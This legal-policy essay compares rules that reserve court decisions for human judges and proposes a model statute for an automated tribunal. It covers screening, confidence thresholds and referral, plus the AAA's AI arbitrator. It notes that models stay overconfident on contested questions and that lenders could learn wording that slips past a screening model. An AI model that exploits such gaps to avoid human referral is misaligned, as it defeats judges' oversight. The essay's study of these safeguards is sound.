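Italy's statute is harder to change because only Parliament can amend it. But until the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, takes full effect, article 15 lets the justice ministry authorise both experiments with AI and its regular use in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. The EU has since postponed important parts of the Act, which seems to prolong the ministry's power. Although the ministry can't authorise a machine to give judgment, it can decide which program summarises the evidence and drafts the ruling in a case where the government is a party.

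It is also unclear how article 15 fits with the rest of the law. Article 1 of the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) requires courts to read the law in line with the AI Act, and article 3 rules out obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act. The Act has no equally clear ban on machine judges. One can reconcile the law with the Act by reading article 15 as a rule about who exercises judicial power, not about how companies build AI. Galgani's *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (2026) finds the Italian rules transitional and their interpretation and application deeply uncertain.

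### What happens to a ruling made in breach

If an Italian judge lets software decide a repair dispute like Maya's and signs the result unread, the loser has to rely on general procedural law, because Article 15 contains no sanction. Under article 161 of Italy's code of civil procedure, a party can normally raise a defect that makes a judgment void only by appealing in time. The exception is a judgment that the judge hasn't signed. Because the judge in this example signed, the ruling would probably stand once the deadline passed, even if the loser learned a year later that software had decided the case.

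Under the CNJ's resolution, a court must suspend, correct or withdraw a tool that turns out to discriminate, and must report harmful incidents to the national committee within 72 hours. The committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character", though it can refer them to a body with the power to act. The resolution has no rule on whether a ruling made with a faulty tool remains valid.

Brazilian litigants may also have trouble discovering a breach, which makes it hard to complain about one. When a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision, the court's internal system must record it, but the judge chooses whether to mention it in the decision.

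The Indian draft gives the parties more recourse. Someone harmed by a forbidden use of AI could apply to the court where it happened, and that court could make whatever orders it thought fit. The draft doesn't settle whether those orders would include cancelling the ruling, and the applicant might have to persuade the same court that broke the rule. The draft also imposes a general duty to verify AI output, but the responsible officer may skip verification by recording reasons in writing. A judge would still have to evaluate the output independently before relying on it in a judgment, which seems hard to do without verifying anything.

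China's policy keeps judges responsible for the judgments they make but has no rule that voids a machine's ruling. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, wants judges to review case details personally and courts to adopt detailed guidelines on AI.

### Reserving a type of reasoning

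Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is the nearest existing model for a partial reservation. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". The margin is the latitude German courts leave officials in applying certain open terms, as when an examiner marks an essay. The section governs administrative decisions, not court judgments, but an agency tribunal could use the same test.

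Section 35a's bar on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation would miss some contested value questions. A vague word in a statute does not by itself create a margin of appreciation, because German courts usually review an official's reading of it in full. For instance, German law requires an authority to ban a trader who is "unreliable", and the courts decide for themselves what that means. The authority has neither discretion nor a margin, so section 35a would let the legislature automate the decision, even though people may disagree about how much tax a trader must owe before she loses her livelihood. Yet the section would bar automating a decision that involves only a trivial discretion, such as whether to extend a deadline by a week.

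The federal legislature can also make exceptions by passing a more specific law. The procedural codes for tax and social security each contain a provision that allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Neither provision explicitly excludes discretionary decisions.

Section 35a doesn't specify the effect of a breach, but under general German administrative law, a decision is void only if its defect is both especially serious and obvious. Any other unlawful decision takes effect and becomes final unless the person affected challenges it in time, usually within a month.

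France has had its rule, in substance, since 1978. Under what is now article 47 of its data protection act, no court decision that involves assessing a person's conduct may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Unlike many later rules, this one applies even when a human makes the decision, so a judge who bases a sentence partly on a computer-generated personality profile breaks it.

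The ban covers only programs that evaluate someone's personality, so a program could still compare a repair shop's invoices with its messages and conclude that the mechanic had been careless. The obstacle would be the second paragraph of article 47, which generally forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing of personal data. It allows some administrative decisions if they disclose the use of an algorithm, but a decision without that disclosure is void. This is a severe penalty for omitting a sentence, though anyone can check whether a decision complies.

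In France, software can make some first decisions about benefits or taxes, but a person must decide any administrative appeal.

### European limits that stop short of a reservation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if they have explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects their interests. A parliament could use the last exception to create an automated tribunal without a judge, as long as the statute included safeguards.

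The right under the GDPR protects only individuals, so if Maya's repair shop were a limited company, she could invoke it but the shop could not. Data protection authorities have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would have to ask judges to enforce the right. The GDPR provides for compensation but has no rule on whether an unlawful judgment still binds the parties.

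The EU's Court of Justice has made article 22 harder to avoid. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, article 22 might still cover a ruling signed by a judge if she nearly always adopts the machine's result. The United Kingdom replaced its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits more automated decisions, with safeguards, and the test for whether a decision is solely automated is whether a human had "meaningful" involvement.

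The AI Act does not prohibit machine judges. Annex III, which is binding, classes as high-risk the AI systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, along with similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. According to recital 61, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals explain an EU law and are not binding by themselves.

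Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require a human to decide each case, and whether such oversight works in practice is a separate question.

Even these protections will reach courts later than planned. The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. It entered into force in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission also has a limited power to add uses to Annex III or remove them, so it could change which uses count as high-risk without a new Act.

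Two international documents also offer advice, but neither is legally binding. One is a 2025 report on AI in judicial systems by Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. The other is UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, which include human oversight among their principles. A judge might cite either document to interpret a vague law, but a litigant couldn't use them alone to overturn a ruling.

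### Whether a machine can be a "tribunal"

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights could limit an automated tribunal much more than the AI Act does. In disputes over civil rights and in criminal cases, it entitles everyone to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have decided whether software can be such a tribunal, and its earlier judgments support different answers.

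In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights described a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its jurisdiction on the basis of rules of law, after proceedings conducted in a prescribed way. Software could meet that description. But in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the court added that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. A test might establish that a program is competent, but integrity is ordinarily a quality of people. The Icelandic case concerned an irregular judicial appointment, though, so the court had no reason to consider machines.

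A state might avoid the question by providing an appeal to a human judge. If an administrative body makes a decision without meeting article 6, a later court hearing can make up for it if that court has "full jurisdiction" to examine the relevant questions of fact and law. The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about ordinary courts, holding in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a criminal case, that they must meet article 6 at first instance even when a party can appeal.

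A legislature that wants to automate small claims would be safer creating a separate body and giving the loser a full rehearing before a judge. Lord Sales's idea of AI as a specialist first-instance decision-maker in planning or welfare, with a human court above it, fits the case law fairly well. The *De Cubber* objection would be stronger if a county court let software decide Maya's claim under the court's own name.

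Sales's other route, the parties' consent, relies on a waiver of article 6 rights. The waiver must be voluntary and unequivocal, come with safeguards and not conflict with an important public interest. A tenant's consent is not very free if the alternative is a two-year wait.

Article 6 doesn't cover every important decision. In *Maaouia v. France* (2000), the court held that Article 6 does not apply to decisions about expelling foreigners, so a person facing deportation would need to rely on other rights. Because Article 6 promises a hearing within a reasonable time, a state that reserves every case for judges but refuses to pay for enough of them may also break the Convention.

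### The texts compared

| Text | What it keeps for humans | Who can change the line | Effect of a breach on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132, article 15 | All judging by magistrates | Parliament | Not specified; general appeal rules apply |
| China, 2022 opinion | All judging | Supreme People's Court | Not specified |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | All judging | CNJ; its committee can reclassify tools | Not specified; the court may have to correct or withdraw the tool |
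| India, 2026 draft | All judging | No one in an individual case; another law prevails | Court makes "appropriate orders" if a harmed party applies |
| Germany, section 35a | Administrative decisions with discretion or a margin of appreciation | Federal legislature, including by special laws | Void if the defect is serious and obvious; otherwise open to challenge |
| France, article 47 | Judging conduct without personality profiling; most solely automated decisions | Parliament, within EU law | Void if an automated administrative decision lacks the required disclosure; otherwise not specified |
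| GDPR, article 22 | Solely automated decisions about individuals, with wide exceptions | EU legislature; national laws can authorise exceptions | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Power to oversee high-risk systems; final decision in a recital only | EU legislature; Commission for Annex III | Not specified |

### A model clause

The following clause illustrates how a statute that creates an automated tribunal could include the combination of criteria. It is written for a country like England, where Parliament can legislate on all of this. Italy would have to amend article 15 before enacting a clause like this.

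1. Only a human judge may decide where a child is to live, whether life support is to end, whether a person is to lose their liberty, or, where the law leaves the court a choice, whether a person is to lose their home.
2. Only a human judge may answer a question of law that is likely to recur and that no higher court has answered.
3. Where the law gives the court discretion or sets an open standard, only a human judge may decide the case, unless:
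   - in each of three test cases of that type, with the facts and the law settled, at least 17 members of a panel of 20 reached the same result; or
   - all the parties agree to an automated ruling, and it affects no one else's interests.
4. The automated tribunal must refer a reserved decision to a human judge before any ruling on it takes effect. Every ruling must state whether a judge or the automated tribunal decided the case. A judge who approves an automated ruling without examining the parties' material has not decided the case.
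5. An automated ruling that breaches subsection 1 is void, but a court may protect anyone who relied on it in good faith. An automated ruling that breaches subsection 2 or 3 binds the parties until a court sets it aside. The court must do so if a party applies within six months of learning of the breach.
6. Only Parliament may shorten the list in subsection 1 or lower the number 17 in subsection 3. The head of the judiciary may reserve further decisions for up to 12 months.
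7. The automated tribunal's power to decide cases expires after five years unless Parliament renews it. Subsections 1 to 6 do not expire.

The clause relies on a panel's vote and never uses the phrase "contested value question". If it used the phrase, every losing party could argue that informed people would rank the values in her case differently, and a court would have to settle that first. The vote is a cruder test, but anyone can look it up. The statute could still define the phrase in a statement of purpose to help judges interpret the rest.

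### The list, the test and the default

A judge must make every decision on the closed list in subsection 1, regardless of any panel result. Courts often read lists narrowly, so subsection 3 adds a general test meant to cover cases like the £80 noise dispute.

Subsection 3 also requires a judge to decide any type of case that nobody has tested, so automation would start slowly. The illustrative court can test 40 files a year, enough for 13 types of case at three files each. At first it could automate only flight claims, fixed debts and other cases that depend on a settled rule. If untested cases went to the machine, the court would clear its backlog sooner, but the machine would be deciding value questions before anyone had looked for them.

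The procedures for finding a reserved question in a file and sending it to a judge are better left to court rules because they will need frequent revision.

### Constitution, statute or court rule

The Brazilian proposal for a "reservation of humanity" is attractive because a constitutional right to a human judge would be the hardest protection to remove, but that would also make it the hardest to correct. If a constitution had reserved "all judicial decisions" for human judges in 2025, a country that later wanted software to decide claims over late flights would have to amend the constitution or pretend that a clerk who clicked to approve the software's decision had made a judgment. A constitution could sensibly guarantee access to a human court at some stage and leave the details to ordinary law.

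Judges can write court rules quickly and know the work better than legislators do, but they would be deciding which decisions only judges may make. Briggs, himself a judge, thinks the public should make that choice. A statute is the best place for the list, the number 17 and the effect of a breach, because voters can see who chose them and elect people to change them.

### What should expire

Expiry dates force a legislature to look again, but it matters which part of the law expires. If the reservation lapsed after five years and Parliament was too busy to renew it, software would gain the power to decide where children live without anyone having chosen to give it that power. Subsection 7 therefore puts the expiry date on the software's authority, so that cases go back to judges if Parliament does nothing.

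If the authorisation expired, a court that relied on the machine for thousands of rulings a year couldn't quickly find enough judges to replace it, so ministers might rush a renewal through with little debate. Publishing the tribunal's results a year before the deadline would reduce that pressure but not remove it. An expiry date still seems worth the risk, given how long one of the English courts' "pilot" directions lasted.

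### Void or open to challenge

Suppose the automated tribunal wrongly decides the New Zealand case and lets the mother move away with the boy. If its ruling is open to challenge, the father has to act before a deadline, perhaps while he is still looking for a lawyer. If the ruling is void, he can ask a judge at any time to decide the case as if it had never been decided. The boy's welfare would still come first, so the judge would not have to send him straight back. The mother should not face punishment for trusting an official order.

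Making every ruling that breaches the reservation void would be much too disruptive. Suppose the tribunal has decided 500 noise disputes a year for two years, and a court then finds that it should have referred them all to a judge. If the rulings are void, judges need to rehear 1,000 cases. At ten hours each, that would take 10,000 hours, or half the illustrative court's judicial time for a year. If the rulings are only open to challenge, and a party challenges 5% of them, judges need to rehear 50 cases, which takes 500 hours. Neighbours in the other cases, who may have settled into their arrangements, can keep them.

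The division in subsection 5 borrows from the German rule on serious and obvious defects. Anyone can see that a case about a child's home is on the list. Whether a dispute raises a new question of law is more debatable, and people need to be able to rely on a ruling while lawyers debate that point.

A party who challenges a ruling doesn't have to show that a judge would have reached a different result. She could rarely prove this on a contested value question, so requiring proof would make the reservation almost unenforceable. Under this rule, some people will win a rehearing and lose again.

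### Who may move the line

Subsection 6 makes it easier to give a decision to judges than to take one away from them. The head of the judiciary could, for example, reserve a new type of privacy claim for judges within days if it proved harder than expected. Ministers have no such power because the government is often a party to cases, and a housing minister might prefer software that orders evictions quickly.

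A judiciary worried about its own future could keep reserving decisions until none were left to automate. The 12-month limit is meant to prevent this, but it can work only if the statute also forbids renewing the same reservation without Parliament's approval.

The panels can also change which cases are reserved for human judges without an amendment to the law. If 17 of 20 members agree in three test cases about laptop repairs, Maya's next dispute goes to the machine. Whoever picks the files and the panel members could therefore shift thousands of cases to the machine by choosing easy files or like-minded people. A body independent of both the ministry and the software's supplier should make both choices. It should draw the files at random from real cases and publish them, with names removed, alongside the votes.

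## Finding reserved questions inside ordinary cases

In an invented case, a gym sues a former member for £480. The claim form shows a signed contract and eight missed payments of £60, so the court's software classifies the case as a fixed debt and assigns it to automated decision. Three weeks later the member files her defence. She says the gym abolished its women-only hours and kept charging her, although she could no longer use the building because her religion forbids her to exercise alongside men. The court may now have to decide whether abolishing the hours was "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", a test in English equality law. Informed people will disagree about how much inconvenience the other members should accept for her sake.

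A dispute about a phone bill can involve disability, illness or bereavement. These facts usually appear in the defence, but sometimes in a single message in a long exhibit. Reserving the questions they raise for a human judge helps the people affected only if the tribunal notices those questions before its ruling takes effect.

### Four ways to trigger a referral

Classification at filing is the cheapest method. The claimant picks a category and answers a few questions, such as whether the case affects a child or someone's home. Software compares the answers and documents with the statute's list and with the types of case that panels have tested, then sends the file to a judge or to the machine. Human courts also sort cases. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, sends cases that fall under settled case law to three judges and others to seven or 17, according to *Through the Lens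 of Split Vote*. In the gym case, however, the software had read only what the claimant wrote, so the tribunal should classify every file again when the defence arrives and after each later upload.

A party can also request a judge. The party names the question, points to the facts that raise it, and explains how the answer could change the result. The other side replies, and a clerk or judge grants or refuses the request. The machine shouldn't rule on the request, because it may have missed the question itself. Ehrlich advises lawyers to tell the human judge when a case involves a clash of values. But many people in an automated tribunal will have no lawyer and may not realise that their complaint about the gym is a legal argument. The form could ask them plainly whether their health, family or beliefs made it harder to do what the other side wanted.

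People can object more precisely once they have seen a draft. Ehrlich describes an appeals court in Riverside, California, that sends the parties a tentative opinion a month or two before they argue the case. An automated tribunal could send both sides its draft ruling and give them a week to point out what it missed.

The machine can also refer a case to a judge itself. It assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the highest probability is its confidence. If its confidence falls below a threshold set by the court, such as 0.9, the machine passes the case to a judge. Computer scientists call this selective prediction, and *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) was an early study of it on human rights cases.

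Finally, a clerk or a second model can screen every draft ruling. The screener reads the draft and the whole file, and stops the ruling if it finds a step that the law reserves for a human. A model screener should receive the draft as someone else's work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers had models rate their confidence in each of four answers. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged roughly 135% to 243% when the answer appeared to come from a user, and 198% to 315% when it appeared to be the model's own.

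### Why confidence misses contested values

Suppose 14 of 20 judges would side with the gym. A model that predicts the majority view could be 97% confident that the gym should win, and it would be right about the majority. That clears the 90% threshold, even though two judges drawn at random would disagree about 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The same model might be only 60% confident about whether a crumpled receipt reads £130 or £180. A court using this threshold would send the receipt to a judge and let the machine decide the religious dispute.

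*Through the Lens of Split Vote* found this gap in older models trained on Strasbourg cases. The models' confidence was an acceptable guide to whether they had predicted the outcome correctly, but it matched how the judges had divided only to a limited extent. The models also had few split votes to learn from, since only about 7% of the rulings on individual articles of the Convention were split. In about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented.

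Another common way to measure uncertainty is to ask a model the same question many times and see whether its answer changes. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts, 20 times each. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from people's on 20 questions, mostly because the models clustered where people varied. When the question was what a city can charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while people's answers typically lay about $75 from the median. A tribunal that relied on repeated answers would conclude that there was little to argue about. (The pattern has exceptions. The models varied more than people did on how long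 the government may detain an immigrant before removal.)

A model's uncertainty is still some evidence that a question is contested. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when three human annotators had split two to one than when they had agreed, and more often still when all three had given different answers. So a tribunal can reasonably treat low confidence as one ground for referring a question to a human judge, as long as it doesn't treat high confidence as permission for the model to decide.

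It may work better to ask the model about the conflict directly, because a rule based on confidence can't detect a case in which the evidence points both ways and the model is confident anyway. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which concerns models that check claims against evidence, makes "conflicting" a separate verdict. The models used that verdict too rarely, even though their instructions allowed it. A screening model might do better if it first had to write the best ruling for the other side.

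A tribunal could also have one model argue for each party and refer the case to a human judge if the ruling changes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. But a weak model might also change its answer on arithmetic, so the tribunal would have to test the method on settled cases first.

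### Systems that answer some cases and pass on the rest

Selective prediction can work well when there is an answer key. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. JEV picked the better of two chatbot responses, and if its confidence was below 0.9, the pair went to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model. JEV sent on 31.5% of the 1,610 pairs, including 85% of those it had judged wrongly. The two models together were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at about 41% of the cost.

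JEV made the remaining errors with high confidence, and they were more common when style was misleading. Among verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, JEV was wrong 1.5% of the time when the better response was more elaborately written, and 7.9% of the time when the worse response was more elaborately written. On a set of general chatbot responses with no reference text to check them against, JEV and two GPT models did little better than chance at spotting false statements, yet their average confidence was above 0.9.

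No single threshold suited every kind of task either. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the system could accept all of JEV's verdicts on one set of problems but only 10% on another. Li and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labelled examples from the work the system will do. Contested value questions have no answer key, so a court's labels would have to record whether a panel split.

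Tests on legal material are less encouraging. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) built a system to predict whether the Strasbourg court had found a violation of the Convention. In repeated trials on 1,000 cases, a tuned version that scored paragraphs by word frequency decided 14% of the cases and was right about 96.8% of those. At that rate, it would decide 140 of every 1,000 cases, get four or five wrong, and leave 860 for people. That accuracy is less impressive given that the court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases. On the cases without a violation, the system missed its accuracy target in 46% of the trials. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, reports this openly and concludes that such a guarantee of accuracy needs more data or a lower target.

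*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested a situation closer to a new question of law. Models read a passage from an American judgment and chose which of five statements described the ruling it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir removed the correct statement and made "none of these" the right answer. Six generative models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those items. JEV did so in only 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did include the correct statement. An automated tribunal that made the same error as the generative models would apply the nearest precedent instead of reporting that no higher court had answered the question.

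Greater accuracy may not solve this problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger or more accurate models were not reliably better at declining questions they couldn't answer. Those models are now old, but Demir's October 2026 results show the problem in recent ones. Asking chatbots how sure they are doesn't solve it either. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), their average stated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10 even though they were less accurate on modern statutory cases. ChatGPT gave wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 6.7% of all cases, and Meta AI did so in 31.7%.

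In Demir's test, when the system accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a cheap decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Choosing between two screens

A court that adds a screen faces a similar trade-off. In an invented example, the court has already sent the obvious cases to judges, and 300 of the remaining 10,000 claims contain a reserved question. A narrow screen catches 90% of these 300 and wrongly flags 5% of the other claims, while a wide one catches 99% and wrongly flags 20%.

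| | Narrow screen | Wide screen |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved questions caught | 270 | 297 |
| Reserved questions missed | 30 | 3 |
| Ordinary files flagged | 485 | 1,940 |
| Total files sent to humans | 755 | 2,237 |
| Flagged files with a reserved question | 36% | 13% |

The wide screen sends 1,482 more files to humans and finds 27 more reserved questions, which is about 55 extra files for each additional question. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check a file, finding each additional question takes about nine hours of the clerk's time. If every flagged file instead goes straight to a judge for two hours, finding each one takes 110 hours of the judge's time. The court should choose the wide screen if missing a reserved question is worse than using those hours.

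In a case about a child's home, nine hours is clearly worth spending, and 110 probably is too. In an £80 noise dispute that the loser can still appeal, even nine may be too much. The court can therefore use the wide screen for the subjects on the statute's list and the narrow one elsewhere. Saka's general version of this rule is to send a case to a human when the chance of an error exceeds the burden of a review divided by the harm of the error. If missing a reserved question is 50 times as bad as checking a file, a clerk should see every file with more than a 2% chance of containing such a question.

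This assumes that the clerk recognises a reserved question when the screen flags one. With the wide screen, 87% of the flags are false alarms, and a clerk who has dismissed six in a row may dismiss the seventh even if it is real. If the clerk wrongly dismisses one in ten of the 297 reserved questions that the wide screen flags, only 267 reach a judge, fewer than the 270 that would do so with the narrow screen and a careful clerk.

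Two narrow screens might do better than one wide one. If each missed 10% of the reserved questions and their mistakes were independent, only 1%, or three questions, would get past both. Together they would flag about 1,243 files, far fewer than the wide screen. But models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of 350 difficult pairs, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. By chance, they would share about five errors, but Li and colleagues found 15. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise found that people disagreed with one another on legal judgments much more than models did. A second model may therefore overlook the same divisive questions as the first, which is a good reason to combine a model with requests from the parties and some screening by clerks.

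The court also has to test how many reserved questions a screen catches, because the ones it misses don't appear in the records. It can do this by planting test files. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* uses appeals in which at least one judge dissented as a stand-in for hard legal questions. A court could rewrite such appeals as ordinary-looking claims, leaving out those where the judges disagreed only about the facts. Of 200 planted files, the narrow screen should miss about 20 and the wide one about two.

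### How courts already refer single questions

Courts have been sending questions to one another for decades. Under article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a national court that needs to know what EU law means can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice. The national court sets out the facts, the relevant national law and the reasons for its doubt. The Court of Justice interprets the EU law, and the national court applies that interpretation and decides who wins. In 2009, for example, the Court of Justice ruled on three-hour flight delays in response to questions from German and Austrian courts.

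A national court whose rulings can't be appealed must refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice unless the answer wouldn't affect the case, the Court has already given it, or it is beyond reasonable doubt. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a national court relying on one of these exceptions must explain why it applies.

If a German judge is convinced that a statute is unconstitutional, and the outcome of her case depends on whether it is valid, the constitution requires her to pause the case and refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. Doubt isn't enough, and she must explain how the case would end if the statute were valid and if it weren't.

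In the United States, a federal court applying state law can "certify" a question to the state's highest court. States commonly require that the answer could decide an issue in the case and that no controlling authority exists. The state court may decline the question or rephrase it.

An automated tribunal could combine these procedures as follows:

1. The tribunal pauses the case, and a duty judge deals with anything urgent.
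2. It sends a judge the full file and a one-page statement of the agreed facts, the disputed facts, the question, and the result under each answer. In the gym case, the member might owe £480 if the change was justified and little or nothing if it wasn't.
3. Both parties have seven days to correct the statement.
4. The judge accepts the question, rewrites it, takes over the whole case, or sends it back with a short reason.
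5. If the judge answers only the question, the tribunal applies the answer, and the judge checks the order before it takes effect.

Doubt should be enough for a referral, as it is in the EU. The German test, which requires the judge to be convinced, suits a judge who wants to set aside an act of parliament. Software held to that test would rarely refer anything, because models can be very confident on divisive questions. The tribunal also needs a deadline for the judge's answer, since the Court of Justice often takes more than a year, which would be far too long for a £480 debt. If the judge misses the deadline, the case should go to another judge rather than back to the software.

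### The question or the whole case

Referring only the question to a judge saves time when the judge can answer it without knowing much about the parties. For example, a judge can decide in a few paragraphs whether the law protects people from software that guesses at an illness from lawful camera footage. The machine can then apply the answer to hundreds of neighbours.

Sending a judge only the value question works badly when the answer depends on the details of the case. If the tribunal asks only whether a mother's wish to be near her family outweighs a boy's weekly visits to his father, it has already decided which details matter. It may have left out that the boy stops eating when his father cancels. The judge needs the whole case and the chance to hear from the parents. The model clause makes the same division between new questions of law and open standards.

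The gym case falls between the two. The machine can safely add up the missed payments, but a judge has to decide both whether the change was justified and how badly it affected the member, because the answers depend on each other. If a judge needed two hours for a question and ten for a whole case, 300 questions would take 600 hours and 300 cases would take 3,000. That saving will tempt courts to separate questions from facts that the judge should consider with them.

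### Invented disputes and hidden ones

A debtor who wants another six months could ask a chatbot for a paragraph about religious belief and paste it into the defence. Giving 1,000 such debtors a ten-hour hearing each would take 10,000 hours, half of the illustrative court's judicial time for a year. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each request would need about 167 hours. The clerk can ask what the gym did, when, and how the answer would change what the debtor owes, without judging whether the belief is sincere. If the debtor can't answer those questions, the case goes back to the automated system.

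In *Foglia v Novello*, a case from around 1980, two Italian parties who agreed with each other arranged a lawsuit so that the Court of Justice would rule on a French tax. The court refused to answer because there was no real dispute. A human judge who receives a referral should be able to refuse it for the same reason.

The tribunal can also make delay less profitable by ordering the debtor to pay any undisputed part of the debt and charging interest on the rest. Penalties for a failed request should be rare, because a person without a lawyer may sincerely misunderstand what counts as discrimination, and a £200 penalty would frighten off the people the reservation is meant to protect.

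Large companies may instead want to keep a question away from judges. A lender with thousands of claims can learn which wording avoids a referral, and can drop any case in which the customer raises a good argument about disability. Li and colleagues' finding about elaborate writing suggests that polish alone might mislead a screening model. Sending a small random share of cases to judges, whatever the screening result, would make it harder to keep questions from them. The court could also ask a company that abandons a case after a referral to explain why.

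The tribunal can also hide value questions unintentionally. Its draft might say, "The tribunal finds that losing the women-only hours caused the member only slight disadvantage." That looks like a finding of fact, so a screen that searches for legal standards may miss it. Patel and colleagues observed that models occasionally treat a variable standard as a fixed rule. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, their models mostly answered 24 hours, with almost no variation. A ruling could state that figure as though someone had looked it up.

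Asking what evidence would change a finding helps show whether it is a value judgment. A timetable could disprove the statement that the gym abolished the hours on 3 March, but no document could settle whether the disadvantage was slight. The tribunal should therefore list its findings of fact separately, with the evidence for each, and the screener should treat any finding without evidence as a possible value judgment.

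The people who run the tribunal may prefer to label a question factual, since every referral to a judge adds to the queue and the budget. They should not be able to raise the referral threshold or narrow the screen on their own. If a party asks for a judge or a screen flags the file, but the case stays with the machine, a named clerk or judge should record the reason. The Court of Justice similarly requires national courts to give reasons when they decline to refer a question to it.

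## Running the automated tribunal so that its rulings can be reviewed

When a case stays with the automated tribunal, a judge may first see it months later, after the losing party has complained. She will want to know what the parties gave the software, what it did with the material, and why one side won. If the tribunal didn't store that information at the time, nobody can reliably reconstruct it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) already set out a detailed procedure for such cases in private arbitration, but they leave some gaps that a court would have to fill.

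### From claim to award in the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitrations, opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025. At first it accepted only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, by its count.

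In an invented case, a roofer claims $40,000 from a warehouse owner, who won't pay because the roof was three weeks late. The case would go roughly like this:

1. The roofer files online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner has ten business days to agree. If the owner refuses, the roofer gets the money back, and any existing agreement to arbitrate with the association leads to a traditional arbitration instead.
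2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each submission. Neither the software nor the arbitrator may consider anything else.
3. The software describes the exhibits and summarises the claims, and the parties correct its descriptions.
4. The software picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias.
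5. The software writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline, and both sides comment on it. The roofer might point out that the timeline omits an email in which the owner accepted a later date.
6. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, edits the software's list of key issues, and gives feedback on its analysis of them.
7. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

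The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describe the later steps in more detail than the rules do. Parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator has misunderstood their evidence. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the comments on the summary are meant to catch such misunderstandings.

However, the parties comment only on the software's account of the case and never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the software concludes that three weeks was an unreasonable delay despite a storm, the roofer finds out from the signed award. He then has ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

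Limiting the system to documents excludes disputes about whether a witness is lying, but not contested value questions. The gym member's religious objection, for example, could be made entirely on paper. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association answered "Not yet" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* when asked whether the system suited complex or subjective cases. It has since opened the system to commercial disputes.

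### Savings without a case count

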